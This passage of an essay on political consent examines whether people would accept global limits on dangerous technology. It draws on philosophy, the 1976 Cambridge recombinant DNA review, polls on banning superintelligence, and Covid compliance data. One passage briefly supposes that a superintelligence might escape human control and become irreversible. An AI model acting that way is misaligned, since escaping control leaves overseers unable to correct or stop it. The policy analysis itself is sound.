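Lazar and Wallace add that emergency powers are for sudden and temporary dangers, whereas climate change leaves time to pass laws. Mittiga answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless governments act together for decades, which would surely be an emergency even though it was neither sudden nor brief. But astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and share their calculations. Estimates of the danger from AI or engineered germs often differ by orders of magnitude, so two honest governments could apply Mittiga's test of necessity and reach opposite answers. His argument is convincing when people can verify the danger, but if they have to take it on trust, whoever estimates the risk would in effect decide how much freedom everyone else keeps.

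### Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon

The ecologist Garrett Hardin accepted that people sometimes have to be forced to restrain themselves, but wanted them to agree to the force. His essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes herdsmen who share a pasture. Each gains the full value of any animal he adds, but they all share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Appeals to conscience fail because the herdsmen who respond to them lose out to those who don't. Hardin's solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taxes work this way. Most people accept compulsory taxes, even if they don't enjoy paying them, because voluntary ones would favour the selfish.

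This is an attractive model for a race to build dangerous technology, since a laboratory might welcome a limit that also bound its competitors. But Hardin's formula requires agreement only from a majority, and he was willing to accept a good deal of unfairness, writing in the same essay that "injustice is preferable to total ruin". His main proposal was to end the freedom to have as many children as one likes.

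In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explained that a majority can overlook that it is trading other people's liberty for its own safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people said that the balance between liberty and security had to shift. Talk of balance implies that each person gives up some liberty in return for some safety. But most Americans gave up very little, while the government detained and questioned members of a minority, mainly Muslim and Arab men. Waldron also pointed out that a loss of liberty does not guarantee any gain in security, and that stronger police powers expose people to a new danger from the state.

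The detector in the earlier mass surveillance example would wrongly flag 820,000 people. Most would probably be people whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as microbiologists, or people the police already distrust. If the other 8.2 billion people voted to approve the system, their vote would be little evidence that it treated those 820,000 fairly.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, object to who makes these judgements. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers has defined what counts as an existential catastrophe, often using contested assumptions about the value of future people and technological progress. Someone who thinks stagnation would be a catastrophe will accept different risks from someone who would be content with a stable, modest society. Cremer and Kemp want wider public deliberation before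 such views shape policy. They overstate Bostrom's support for surveillance, but their main objection does not depend on that claim. Experts may know better than the public how likely a disaster is, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much freedom is worth losing to prevent it.

### What kind of consent a global rule could obtain

Philosophers distinguish express consent, which people actually give; tacit consent, which is inferred from their behaviour; and hypothetical consent, which they would give if they were reasonable. A global rule could have only limited consent of each kind.

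Express consent is the most convincing kind, but as Mittiga notes, very few people have ever given it even to their own government. No worldwide rule could obtain it from everyone. If 99 per cent of the world's population voted for a rule, about 82 million people would still not have consented. A treaty can obtain the express consent of states. That consent counts for more where a government answers to its voters, but a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to sign. Bostrom's argument requires that no country be free to opt out, so a system of universal surveillance would eventually have to do without even the consent of states.

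John Locke argued that people can consent to a government tacitly. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels on its roads thereby agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The objection is even stronger against a global rule, because even people who can afford to emigrate cannot escape it.

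The remaining option for defenders of a limit is to appeal to hypothetical consent. They could say that any reasonable person who understood the danger would accept the limit, much as a doctor assumes that an unconscious patient would agree to surgery. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have agreed to a price yesterday is not obliged to pay it today. Hypothetical consent can still help to show that a rule is fair and acceptable, but it does not show that any particular body has the right to impose it. The comparison with surgery is also weaker if the control is secret, because a patient can complain after waking up, while people under a secret control might never learn what they had supposedly agreed to.

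### Why people obey

People might still obey a regime they had not really consented to, and two theories of obedience predict when. The psychologist Tom Tyler based *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be punished. Their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether police and judges had listened to them, treated them politely and seemed neutral, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted.

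The political scientist Margaret Levi studied a much heavier demand, military service, in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), which compares six democracies over about two centuries. Levi found that citizens are more willing to serve when they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. She calls this contingent consent. In the First World War, French Canadians volunteered at lower rates than other Canadians and resisted conscription. Many of them distrusted the English-speaking majority, which had restricted schooling in French. In 1942 the Canadian government held a vote on whether to release it from a promise not to conscript men for overseas service. Nearly two-thirds of voters agreed, but more than 70 per cent of those in Quebec voted against it. A world majority could likewise override the opposition of a whole region.

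The two theories overlap, since fair treatment is one reason to trust a government, but they emphasize different weaknesses in a secretive global regime:

| How the regime works | Tyler's theory predicts | Levi's theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| It hears appeals and explains its decisions, but conceals whether other countries comply | Fairly willing obedience | Reluctance, because people suspect that rivals are cheating |
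| It publishes inspection results for every country, but gives nobody a hearing | Resentment, even among people who support the goal | Better compliance, if people trust the inspectors |
| It conceals both its reasons and its results | Obedience mainly from fear | Obedience mainly from fear |

Tyler's evidence is a weaker guide here than Levi's. He studied minor laws in one American city, and his interviews are better evidence that fairness and obedience go together than that one causes the other. A biologist asked to abandon a career is also more like a conscript than a motorist. Levi's theory also explains why an arms race is hard to stop even when everyone involved wants to stop it. Researchers who favour a halt may keep working if they believe a foreign laboratory is secretly continuing.

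Covert surveillance doesn't need the people it watches to obey, so neither theory rules it out at first. But it needs cooperation from its staff and from people who report suspicious behaviour. If someone exposed it, the public would have reason to doubt every other assurance from the same authorities.

### Conditions for a legitimate global institution

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard that a real institution could meet. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they reject the idea that the consent of states is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones may have little choice. They also think it unrealistic to demand a worldwide democracy. Their standard has these main parts:

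1. Democratic states consent to the institution, and continue to do so.
2. It does not persistently violate the most basic human rights.
3. It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
4. It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
5. Outsiders can get enough reliable information to judge all this, and can challenge the institution's goals as well as its conduct.

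An agency that inspected data centres could plausibly meet these conditions if it published its findings and other democracies could leave or demand changes. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement starts with the United States and China. It might not work without China, but China's signature would not help to meet the first condition, so many more democracies would need to support it.

The Panopticon would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. Bostrom expects it to pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. An authority that had won support by promising to look only for weapons of mass destruction would break that promise as soon as it used the cameras to catch shoplifters. If it kept its methods secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the promise. The third condition is difficult for any preventive body to meet, because nobody can observe the disasters it prevented.

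Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that people should judge global AI rules by both the process that produces them and their results. They report that international organizations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than the 154 from national authorities, but that none of these organizations had become the central regulator. A citizen who objected to the emerging rules would have struggled to know whom to challenge.

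### The recombinant DNA review in Cambridge, Massachusetts

People living near a dangerous technology have sometimes decided for themselves how to control it. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, a city of about 100,000 people, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The laboratory would be P3, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research.

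Hardly anyone in the city knew about the plan. Harvard had announced a public meeting in a short notice among a local newspaper's classified advertisements, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and one threatened to move his office if the university built it. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, put the dispute on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, then heard about the dispute.

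Vellucci held two crowded public hearings. Residents carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", and councillors asked whether the risk was zero. Scientists answered in probabilities, which reassured few people. Some scientists had already paused their work voluntarily, but a resident later told Cambridge Day (2026) that the public took this as a sign of guilt. On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion* from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had opposed the laboratory.

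The council also asked for a review board. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones who disagreed and he could find hardly any who had not taken a side. Instead he appointed residents from different walks of life, none of whom had experience of biological research. They included a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became chairman.

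The board worked much like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Its members considered only the danger to public health, setting aside the philosophical questions that genetic engineering raised and whether restrictions would make the universities lose money or staff. In a unanimous report dated December 21, 1976, they recommended letting the research go ahead at P3 under the NIH's rules and some additional rules of their own.

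The most important addition required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this stricter than necessary. But Dalton reported at the time, in *DNA, Eventually*, that both Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work. Panels rarely earn the respect of experts on both sides, and this case suggests that people with no scientific training can judge a technical dispute if they have enough time and can question the witnesses.

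The council had already extended the moratorium by three months, and it added another 30 days so that it could turn the report into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, report unusual illnesses among them and include a community representative on their safety committees. It also banned the most hazardous experiments, set a fine of $200 a day for violations and created a city committee that could inspect laboratories. After his proposal for a total ban failed, Vellucci joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance on February 7, but he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Barbara Ackermann, who had guided the proposals through the council, said that if the city stopped scientists from working in laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby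 town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

Some scientists resented the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. But over the next few years, the rules attracted business. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because the dispute there was over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no such rules, and gave up after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and nobody has linked recombinant DNA research to a public health crisis there or anywhere else.

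The Cambridge Public Health Department credits the review with lasting trust. Its *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) describes residents who feel protected by the process and now complain mostly about noise, light and parking. But a regulator's view of its own popularity is weak evidence, and jobs also helped win public acceptance. Scheffler reports that before a vote in 1982, Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company and its taxes in the city.

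Several features of the Cambridge case would be hard to reproduce for a global control. The board could read the safety rules and discuss them openly, since none of the information was especially dangerous. It considered accidents but not deliberate misuse, which the geneticist George Church thinks was a serious omission. Its decision also protected Cambridge only from laboratories in Cambridge. During the dispute, a Harvard official asked why people were talking only about the city when an escaped organism might spread anywhere. He meant to calm residents, but he had identified a real limit to local consent. If the danger was global, eight residents and nine councillors were accepting it on behalf of billions of people who had not been consulted.

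Larger assemblies could represent more of those people. Mittiga defends emergency powers, but he thinks the best hope on climate change is citizens' assemblies with legal authority and members chosen by lot. The Cambridge board took about 800 hours of its members' time in total, which even a small town could manage. Giving a global assembly authority would be harder, because no elected body could turn its recommendations into law for the whole world, as Cambridge's council could for the city.

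### Consent to the ban and consent to the technology

In Cambridge the moratorium expired unless the council renewed it, so those who wanted to stop the research had to keep winning votes. The *Statement on Superintelligence* instead puts the burden on those who want to proceed. Published on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By contrast, the ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is permanent.

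Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement's first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. This range shows unusually broad agreement among public figures. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, or about one for every 115,000 people worldwide. Because the signatories are so few and self-selected, their signatures cannot show that the public has consented to a ban.

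The statement requires public support for ending a ban on superintelligence but not for starting one, and this choice of default could decide the outcome. Suppose that 45 per cent of people want to allow superintelligence, 45 per cent want to ban it and 10 per cent are undecided. With opinion split this way, the ban stays if lifting it requires strong public support, but development continues if imposing the ban requires that support.

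The case for putting the burden on developers comes from Jonas's point about gambling. A company that builds something that might kill everyone is risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it. A ban also keeps the choice open, because people can lift it later, whereas they may not be able to undo a superintelligence that escapes their control. One objection is that nearly every new technology puts somebody at risk without their agreement, so a general rule requiring consent would stop almost all invention. Another is that a ban can also do irreversible harm. If advanced AI would have cured a disease, lifting the ban later would not help the people who had already died of it. These objections are strong against requiring consent for ordinary technologies, but much weaker when a technology might kill everyone who could have benefited from it.

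This reasoning supports a ban on a few companies better than it supports the means of enforcing it. Someone could sign the statement and still refuse to let an inspector search their laptop. A camera network or a secret police force may be as hard to undo as the technology it was meant to stop, so the argument that a ban keeps options open does not apply to them. Governments would therefore need separate agreement for each intrusive measure, and agreement to halt work in a few data centres would not cover monitoring at home.

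The statement also leaves open whose support would count. If public support meant a majority of the world's population, other countries could lift the ban even if every American objected, since Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. If every country had to agree, a single government could keep the ban in place forever. The ban would also continue if most people wanted superintelligence but most researchers still thought it unsafe, because the scientific condition would not be met.

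## What surveys show about willingness to accept limits

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its ban in place until the public strongly supported lifting it, so somebody would have to measure public support, which is usually done with opinion polls. American polls already find large majorities for slowing AI down. But almost all of their questions concern limits on AI companies rather than individuals, and someone who wants companies restricted may be unwilling to accept restrictions on themselves.

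### What the polls of September 2026 measured

Several organizations polled Americans about AI in September 2026, the same month that employees of leading AI companies publicly warned it could kill everyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on September 18 that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll on the pace of development by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered a poll on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Mousicos's *Superintelligent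 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked voters about companies that build superintelligence.

| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Who would be restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, results published September 9 | Pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | AI developers |
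| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Nobody in particular |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose | AI companies |
| Quinnipiac | US adults, results published September 30 | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | AI companies |

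Most people would not consider slowing AI down, as Quinnipiac phrased it, a sacrifice. AP-NORC found that 64 per cent already think AI is developing too fast, and they would probably welcome a delay. To measure what people would give up for safety, pollsters have to ask about something people want to keep, such as their privacy, their job or a product they use.

Fear of AI also does not always lead people to support the strictest limits. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, at least 43 per cent were concerned but did not choose to stop.

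When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. This makes it harder to read these polls as support for upstream control, because limits on laboratories do little to prevent misuse of a model that people can already download. The result also does not show whether those who fear misuse would accept monitoring of users.

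The 68 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar bill is also difficult to interpret. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who liked only one had to accept or reject both. Common Dreams' account of the question mentions neither the prison terms nor the ban on possessing forbidden systems. Support crossed party lines, with 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans in favour. The result is good evidence that voters like the general idea of the bill but only weak evidence that they would accept its enforcement.

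Respondents in the AP-NORC poll did not have to choose between their goals either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. Slowing AI might mean giving up some growth, and these answers do not show how many people would accept that.

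Other polls from 2026 show the same pattern. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to have authority to block risky ones. Both measures would apply to a handful of firms.

### How wording and sponsorship change the answers

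Many AI polls come from organizations that want AI restricted. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative the pollsters offered. Varying the alternatives is good practice, since a policy can look popular only because the other options are worse. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. But the institute also exists to persuade people that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and it has a sister organization that campaigns for legislation, according to its *New Polling*.

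A sponsor can honestly influence a survey's results by choosing what to ask. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which may be true of its own questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. The parties were also 22 points apart when AP-NORC asked whether AI is developing too fast. People in both parties can agree that powerful AI should have an off switch but disagree about how much they would give up to get one.

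A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which do not campaign for a pause, also found that most people want slower development. Sponsorship therefore does not explain why there are majorities, and is more likely to affect how large they look and which policy they seem to support.

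The order of questions can matter too. The advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September 2025. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) first lists a question about whether people might use AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, then one about whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. If respondents answered in that order, they had just been thinking about weapons of mass destruction when they reached the question about proving safety.

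According to Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79 per cent of voters wanted companies to prove safety first, while 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Support may have been 22 points lower for the second question partly because it mentioned slower progress. Only that question mentioned government, so distrust of government may also have lowered support, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures alone.

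Mentioning a rival country can also reduce support. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but that the threat of China becoming the world leader could weaken this support. Support for a worldwide agreement may be higher than this poll suggests, because the agreement would bind China too. It could also be lower if people doubted that China would comply.

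Survey questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement are also a problem, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent agreed that people need to keep up with its advance. The two views are compatible, but these results don't show which one people would put first if a slowdown meant falling behind.

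Many respondents also know little about the subject. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce if everyone had to answer every item. The Cambridge review board showed that people can decide how much risk they will tolerate without technical knowledge, but its members had plenty of time to question witnesses. Someone who hears "superintelligence" in a telephone interview has a few seconds to decide what it means.

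The margin of error that pollsters publish measures only the uncertainty from questioning a sample instead of everyone, so it doesn't account for any of these problems. Fox News adds a warning to its polls that question wording and order can also influence results.

### What people would give up themselves

Some surveys ask about limits that would affect respondents themselves. The Tony Blair Institute's *Trust in Technology* (2022) reports what people in 26 countries thought of temporary internet shutdowns. A majority accepted a shutdown for only one reason, a cyberattack by a foreign country. People were generally unwilling to accept one in response to protests or civil unrest, which are the reasons governments often give. This suggests that many people accept a serious restriction when they can see an outside threat, but reject it when the government could be protecting itself.

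People in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, where governments had restricted the internet before, were more willing than people in the other countries surveyed to accept a shutdown that would stop false news before an election. They may have grown used to restrictions, or governments may restrict the internet where fewer people object. The institute drew its respondents from online panels, which leave out people without internet access.

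Support for a measure depends heavily on whether people think it is aimed at them. In a January 2006 poll by the *New York Times* and CBS News, large majorities were willing to let the government monitor the calls and emails of Americans it was suspicious of, but opposed the same monitoring of "ordinary Americans". Approval of President George W. Bush's programme of wiretapping without warrants was 53 per cent when the question mentioned reducing the threat of terrorism and 46 per cent when it did not. Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor everyone, so a question about monitoring suspects would greatly overstate support for it.

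*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), by the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver, reports a national telephone survey of 1,448 American adults conducted between November 2001 and January 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks. Because nearly everyone values both freedom and safety, interviewers asked people to choose between paired statements. In one pair, about 45 per cent chose the statement that curbing terrorism would require giving up some civil liberties, and 55 per cent chose the one that the country should preserve its freedoms above all, even if some risk of terrorism remained. People were much readier to carry a national identity card than to let police search property without a warrant.

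Davis and Silver found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to trade liberties for security. The less people trusted the federal government, the less willing they were to make that trade, however threatened they felt. Black Americans were much less willing than white or Latino Americans, even after Davis and Silver controlled for other differences. Liberals were less willing than conservatives, but the gap was smaller among people who felt a serious threat. These are correlations, and people who already favoured strict security may have been more inclined to report fear. The pattern still fits Levi's idea of contingent consent.

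Americans' willingness to trade civil liberties for security faded in the decade after the September 11 attacks. The Pew Research Center asked them whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Soon after the attacks 55 per cent said yes, but by 2011 only 40 per cent did.

Covid-19 let researchers study the same trade-off in many countries at once. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), the economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues analysed surveys of hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries. The questions covered giving up one's own rights and measures such as relaxing privacy protections and suspending democratic procedures. Many people were willing to give up rights for better public health, and those who worried more about their health were more willing. People in China were more willing than people in the United States, though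 some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticize their government's actions. Willingness declined gradually as the pandemic went on, then levelled off.

In experiments, Alsan and colleagues also gave randomly chosen respondents extra information, which changed their answers. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than a correlation. The result suggests that people do not treat civil liberties as sacred, and that a credible warning can change how much restriction they will accept.

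These studies give some evidence for Bostrom's prediction that people would accept harsh policing after terrorists had destroyed several cities. They do not settle whether people would accept it beforehand, because the interviews took place after the 2001 attacks had happened and the pandemic had begun. Support also faded, which is a problem for a system that would have to run for as long as the dangerous technology existed.

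National averages can hide differences between groups. Alsan and colleagues found that people who were disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to sacrifice rights than more advantaged people in the same country. Black Americans were similarly reluctant in Davis and Silver's survey. People who expect the police to treat them badly have more to lose from stronger police powers, so a majority in favour may consist largely of people who would rarely face those powers. Waldron objects to talk of balance for this reason, and showing that a certain percentage of a country supports the limits does not answer his objection.

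Distrust increases support for limits on companies but reduces support for limits on citizens. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want those companies restricted. Gallup found that people who wanted to keep safety rules, even if that slowed development, trusted AI less than people who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. But Labow reports that 39 per cent of Americans trust neither major party to handle AI well, and people who distrust politicians have a reason to refuse them access to their home computers. A general fall in trust could therefore make a ban on superintelligence more popular and preventive policing less popular.

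### Whether people want a global authority

Americans often prefer international bodies when pollsters ask who should handle AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 registered voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked who should "manage risks from advanced AI". More than half of each group chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of researchers chose technology companies.

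That option covers bodies with very different powers, from a charity that can publish nonbinding advice to a treaty organization that might inspect laboratories or order them to close. The Future of Life Institute found a similar preference for international scientific organizations, which people may see as sources of expertise rather than a kind of government. Neither result shows that people would obey an international agency that overruled their own country.

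Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked about such powers more directly in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022). In their experiment, respondents in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States compared imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine ways, including how much authority it had over countries and who controlled its decisions. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one raised or lowered a design's popularity.

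Respondents generally wanted to maintain or increase the UN's authority, and they favoured giving control to bodies that would represent citizens more directly. This gives some reason to think a global agency could win real consent. However, their opinions also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. A global authority over AI would have to take influence from the countries that lead in the technology, and it could hardly work without them.

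In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked people in 17 countries about a world government. Support was stronger when they described it as democratic and confined to global issues. Most people in nearly every country then favoured the idea, with the United States the main exception. Scher and colleagues' agreement would begin with the United States and China, so American resistance would be a bigger obstacle to it than the worldwide average suggests. The respondents were also approving a democratic government, so their answers don't show that they would accept a secretive police agency.

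People who work with international organizations may misjudge how the public sees those organizations. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues compared how much confidence elites and the general public had in six organizations, including the UN and the World Health Organization. The study covered Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and the elites worked in politics, government administration, business, the media, research and civil society. On average, elites had more confidence than the public in all six organizations, and this gap appeared in four of the five countries. Much of it came from differences in social position, political values, trust in national institutions and how closely people identified with the wider world.

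This kind of confidence is a measure of sociological legitimacy. The gap does not conflict with Ghassim and colleagues' results, because people who lack confidence in today's UN may want a different UN. But the officials negotiating a global agency for dangerous technologies would come from the group that trusts such agencies more. They could easily sign an agreement that seemed acceptable to everyone they knew and then find that voters resented it.

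### A question that would measure acceptance better

A better survey would tell respondents what they would have to give up and vary the details of the agreement. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve did this for climate treaties in 2013, and support fell as the cost to the respondent's household rose. For AI, each person could receive one version of the following question, with a computer choosing at random between the alternatives in brackets:

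> Some experts think there is almost no chance that someone will use AI to kill millions of people in the next ten years. Others put the chance at about 1 in 20. Your government could join an agreement meant to reduce this danger. Under the agreement, [companies could not build more powerful AI / a program on your own phone and computer would report which AI models you run]. [Nearly all / About half] of the world's countries would take part. [An independent court / The agency that enforces the agreement] would hear complaints. The agreement would last for [two years / as long as the agency thought necessary]. Should your government join: yes, no or not sure?

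The most useful comparison is between the two limits. If 70 per cent of people accepted the agreement when it restricted companies and 40 per cent when it put a program on their own devices, the 30-point difference would show how far existing polls might mislead a government that planned to monitor the public. Varying the number of countries tests Levi's claim that people accept burdens more readily when others share them. The wording about complaints tests whether people care about being at an agency's mercy, as Pettit thinks they should.

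The four pairs of alternatives produce 16 versions. With 3,200 respondents, about 1,600 would see each alternative, and the margin of error on the difference between two alternatives would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers should recruit a larger sample so that they can also compare small groups within the population, because the people most exposed to the police may answer differently from everyone else.

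Some people would lose track of such a long question, so researchers would have to test it on a small group first. Respondents might also say yes to a program they would delete the next day. To check for this, researchers could offer people who said yes a harmless version to install for a week and record how many kept it.

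## How people responded to limits on movement

People who accept a limit in a survey may ignore it once it begins. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how people respond to actual limits. By early April 2020, governments had ordered or urged about half the world's population to stay at home, and more democracies were restricting movement at once than ever before. Most people obeyed at first, but over the following months they followed some rules much better than others.

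### Which rules people kept

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) tracked behaviour from March to December 2020, before vaccination began. It used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, nearly all of them rich democracies, and phone location data from 124 countries. Governments kept tightening and loosening their rules, so the study adjusted for how strict the rules were to measure whether people became more or less careful under the same level of restriction.

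| Behaviour | Source | Change after five to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | Survey, five-point scale | Down 0.68 points |
| Avoiding going out | Survey, five-point scale | Down 0.54 points |
| Time spent at home | Phones | Down 6.8 percentage points |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues | Phones | Up 19.3 percentage points |
| Wearing a mask | Survey, five-point scale | Up 0.73 points |

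Compared with the first 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure, physical distancing fell by about 15 per cent in the surveys. The decline was larger in the phone data, where people gave up about 45 per cent of the change they had made to their movements in the first month. The two scales are not directly comparable, and people may also have told interviewers that they were more careful than they were. The decline slowed over time, and in the autumn people reversed between 15 and 19 per cent of it.

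Mask wearing rose throughout, even during the European summer, when the danger seemed lower. Petherick and colleagues suggest that wearing a mask, like wearing a seat belt, takes little effort and soon becomes a habit, whereas each further month away from friends is harder than the last. Distancing declined more steeply in rich countries than in poor ones, so financial need alone does not explain the decline.

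Weariness was probably one reason some people did not fully follow the limits. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who were more tired of the precautions said they followed them less. In an accompanying experiment with 1,584 people, fatigue also reduced their intention to follow the advice. The length of a limit may affect public support more than its strictness. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people found longer lockdowns much less acceptable, but the extent of the restrictions made little difference.

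Governments can also worry too much about fatigue. According to *Flagging vs rising adherence*, the researchers' account of the Petherick study, some governments that were slow to act in 2020, including Britain's, had cited doubts that people would keep to the rules. Distancing declined, but more than half of the initial change in movement lasted at least six months.

### Trust, fairness and officials who broke the rules

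Levi's contingent consent depends on trust in both the government and other people. During the pandemic, trust in other people seems to have mattered more. Petherick and colleagues compared 50 countries and found that distancing declined faster where people trusted each other less, while trust in institutions made no clear difference. After six to seven months, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by about 15 percentage points more in countries where people were less inclined to trust strangers.

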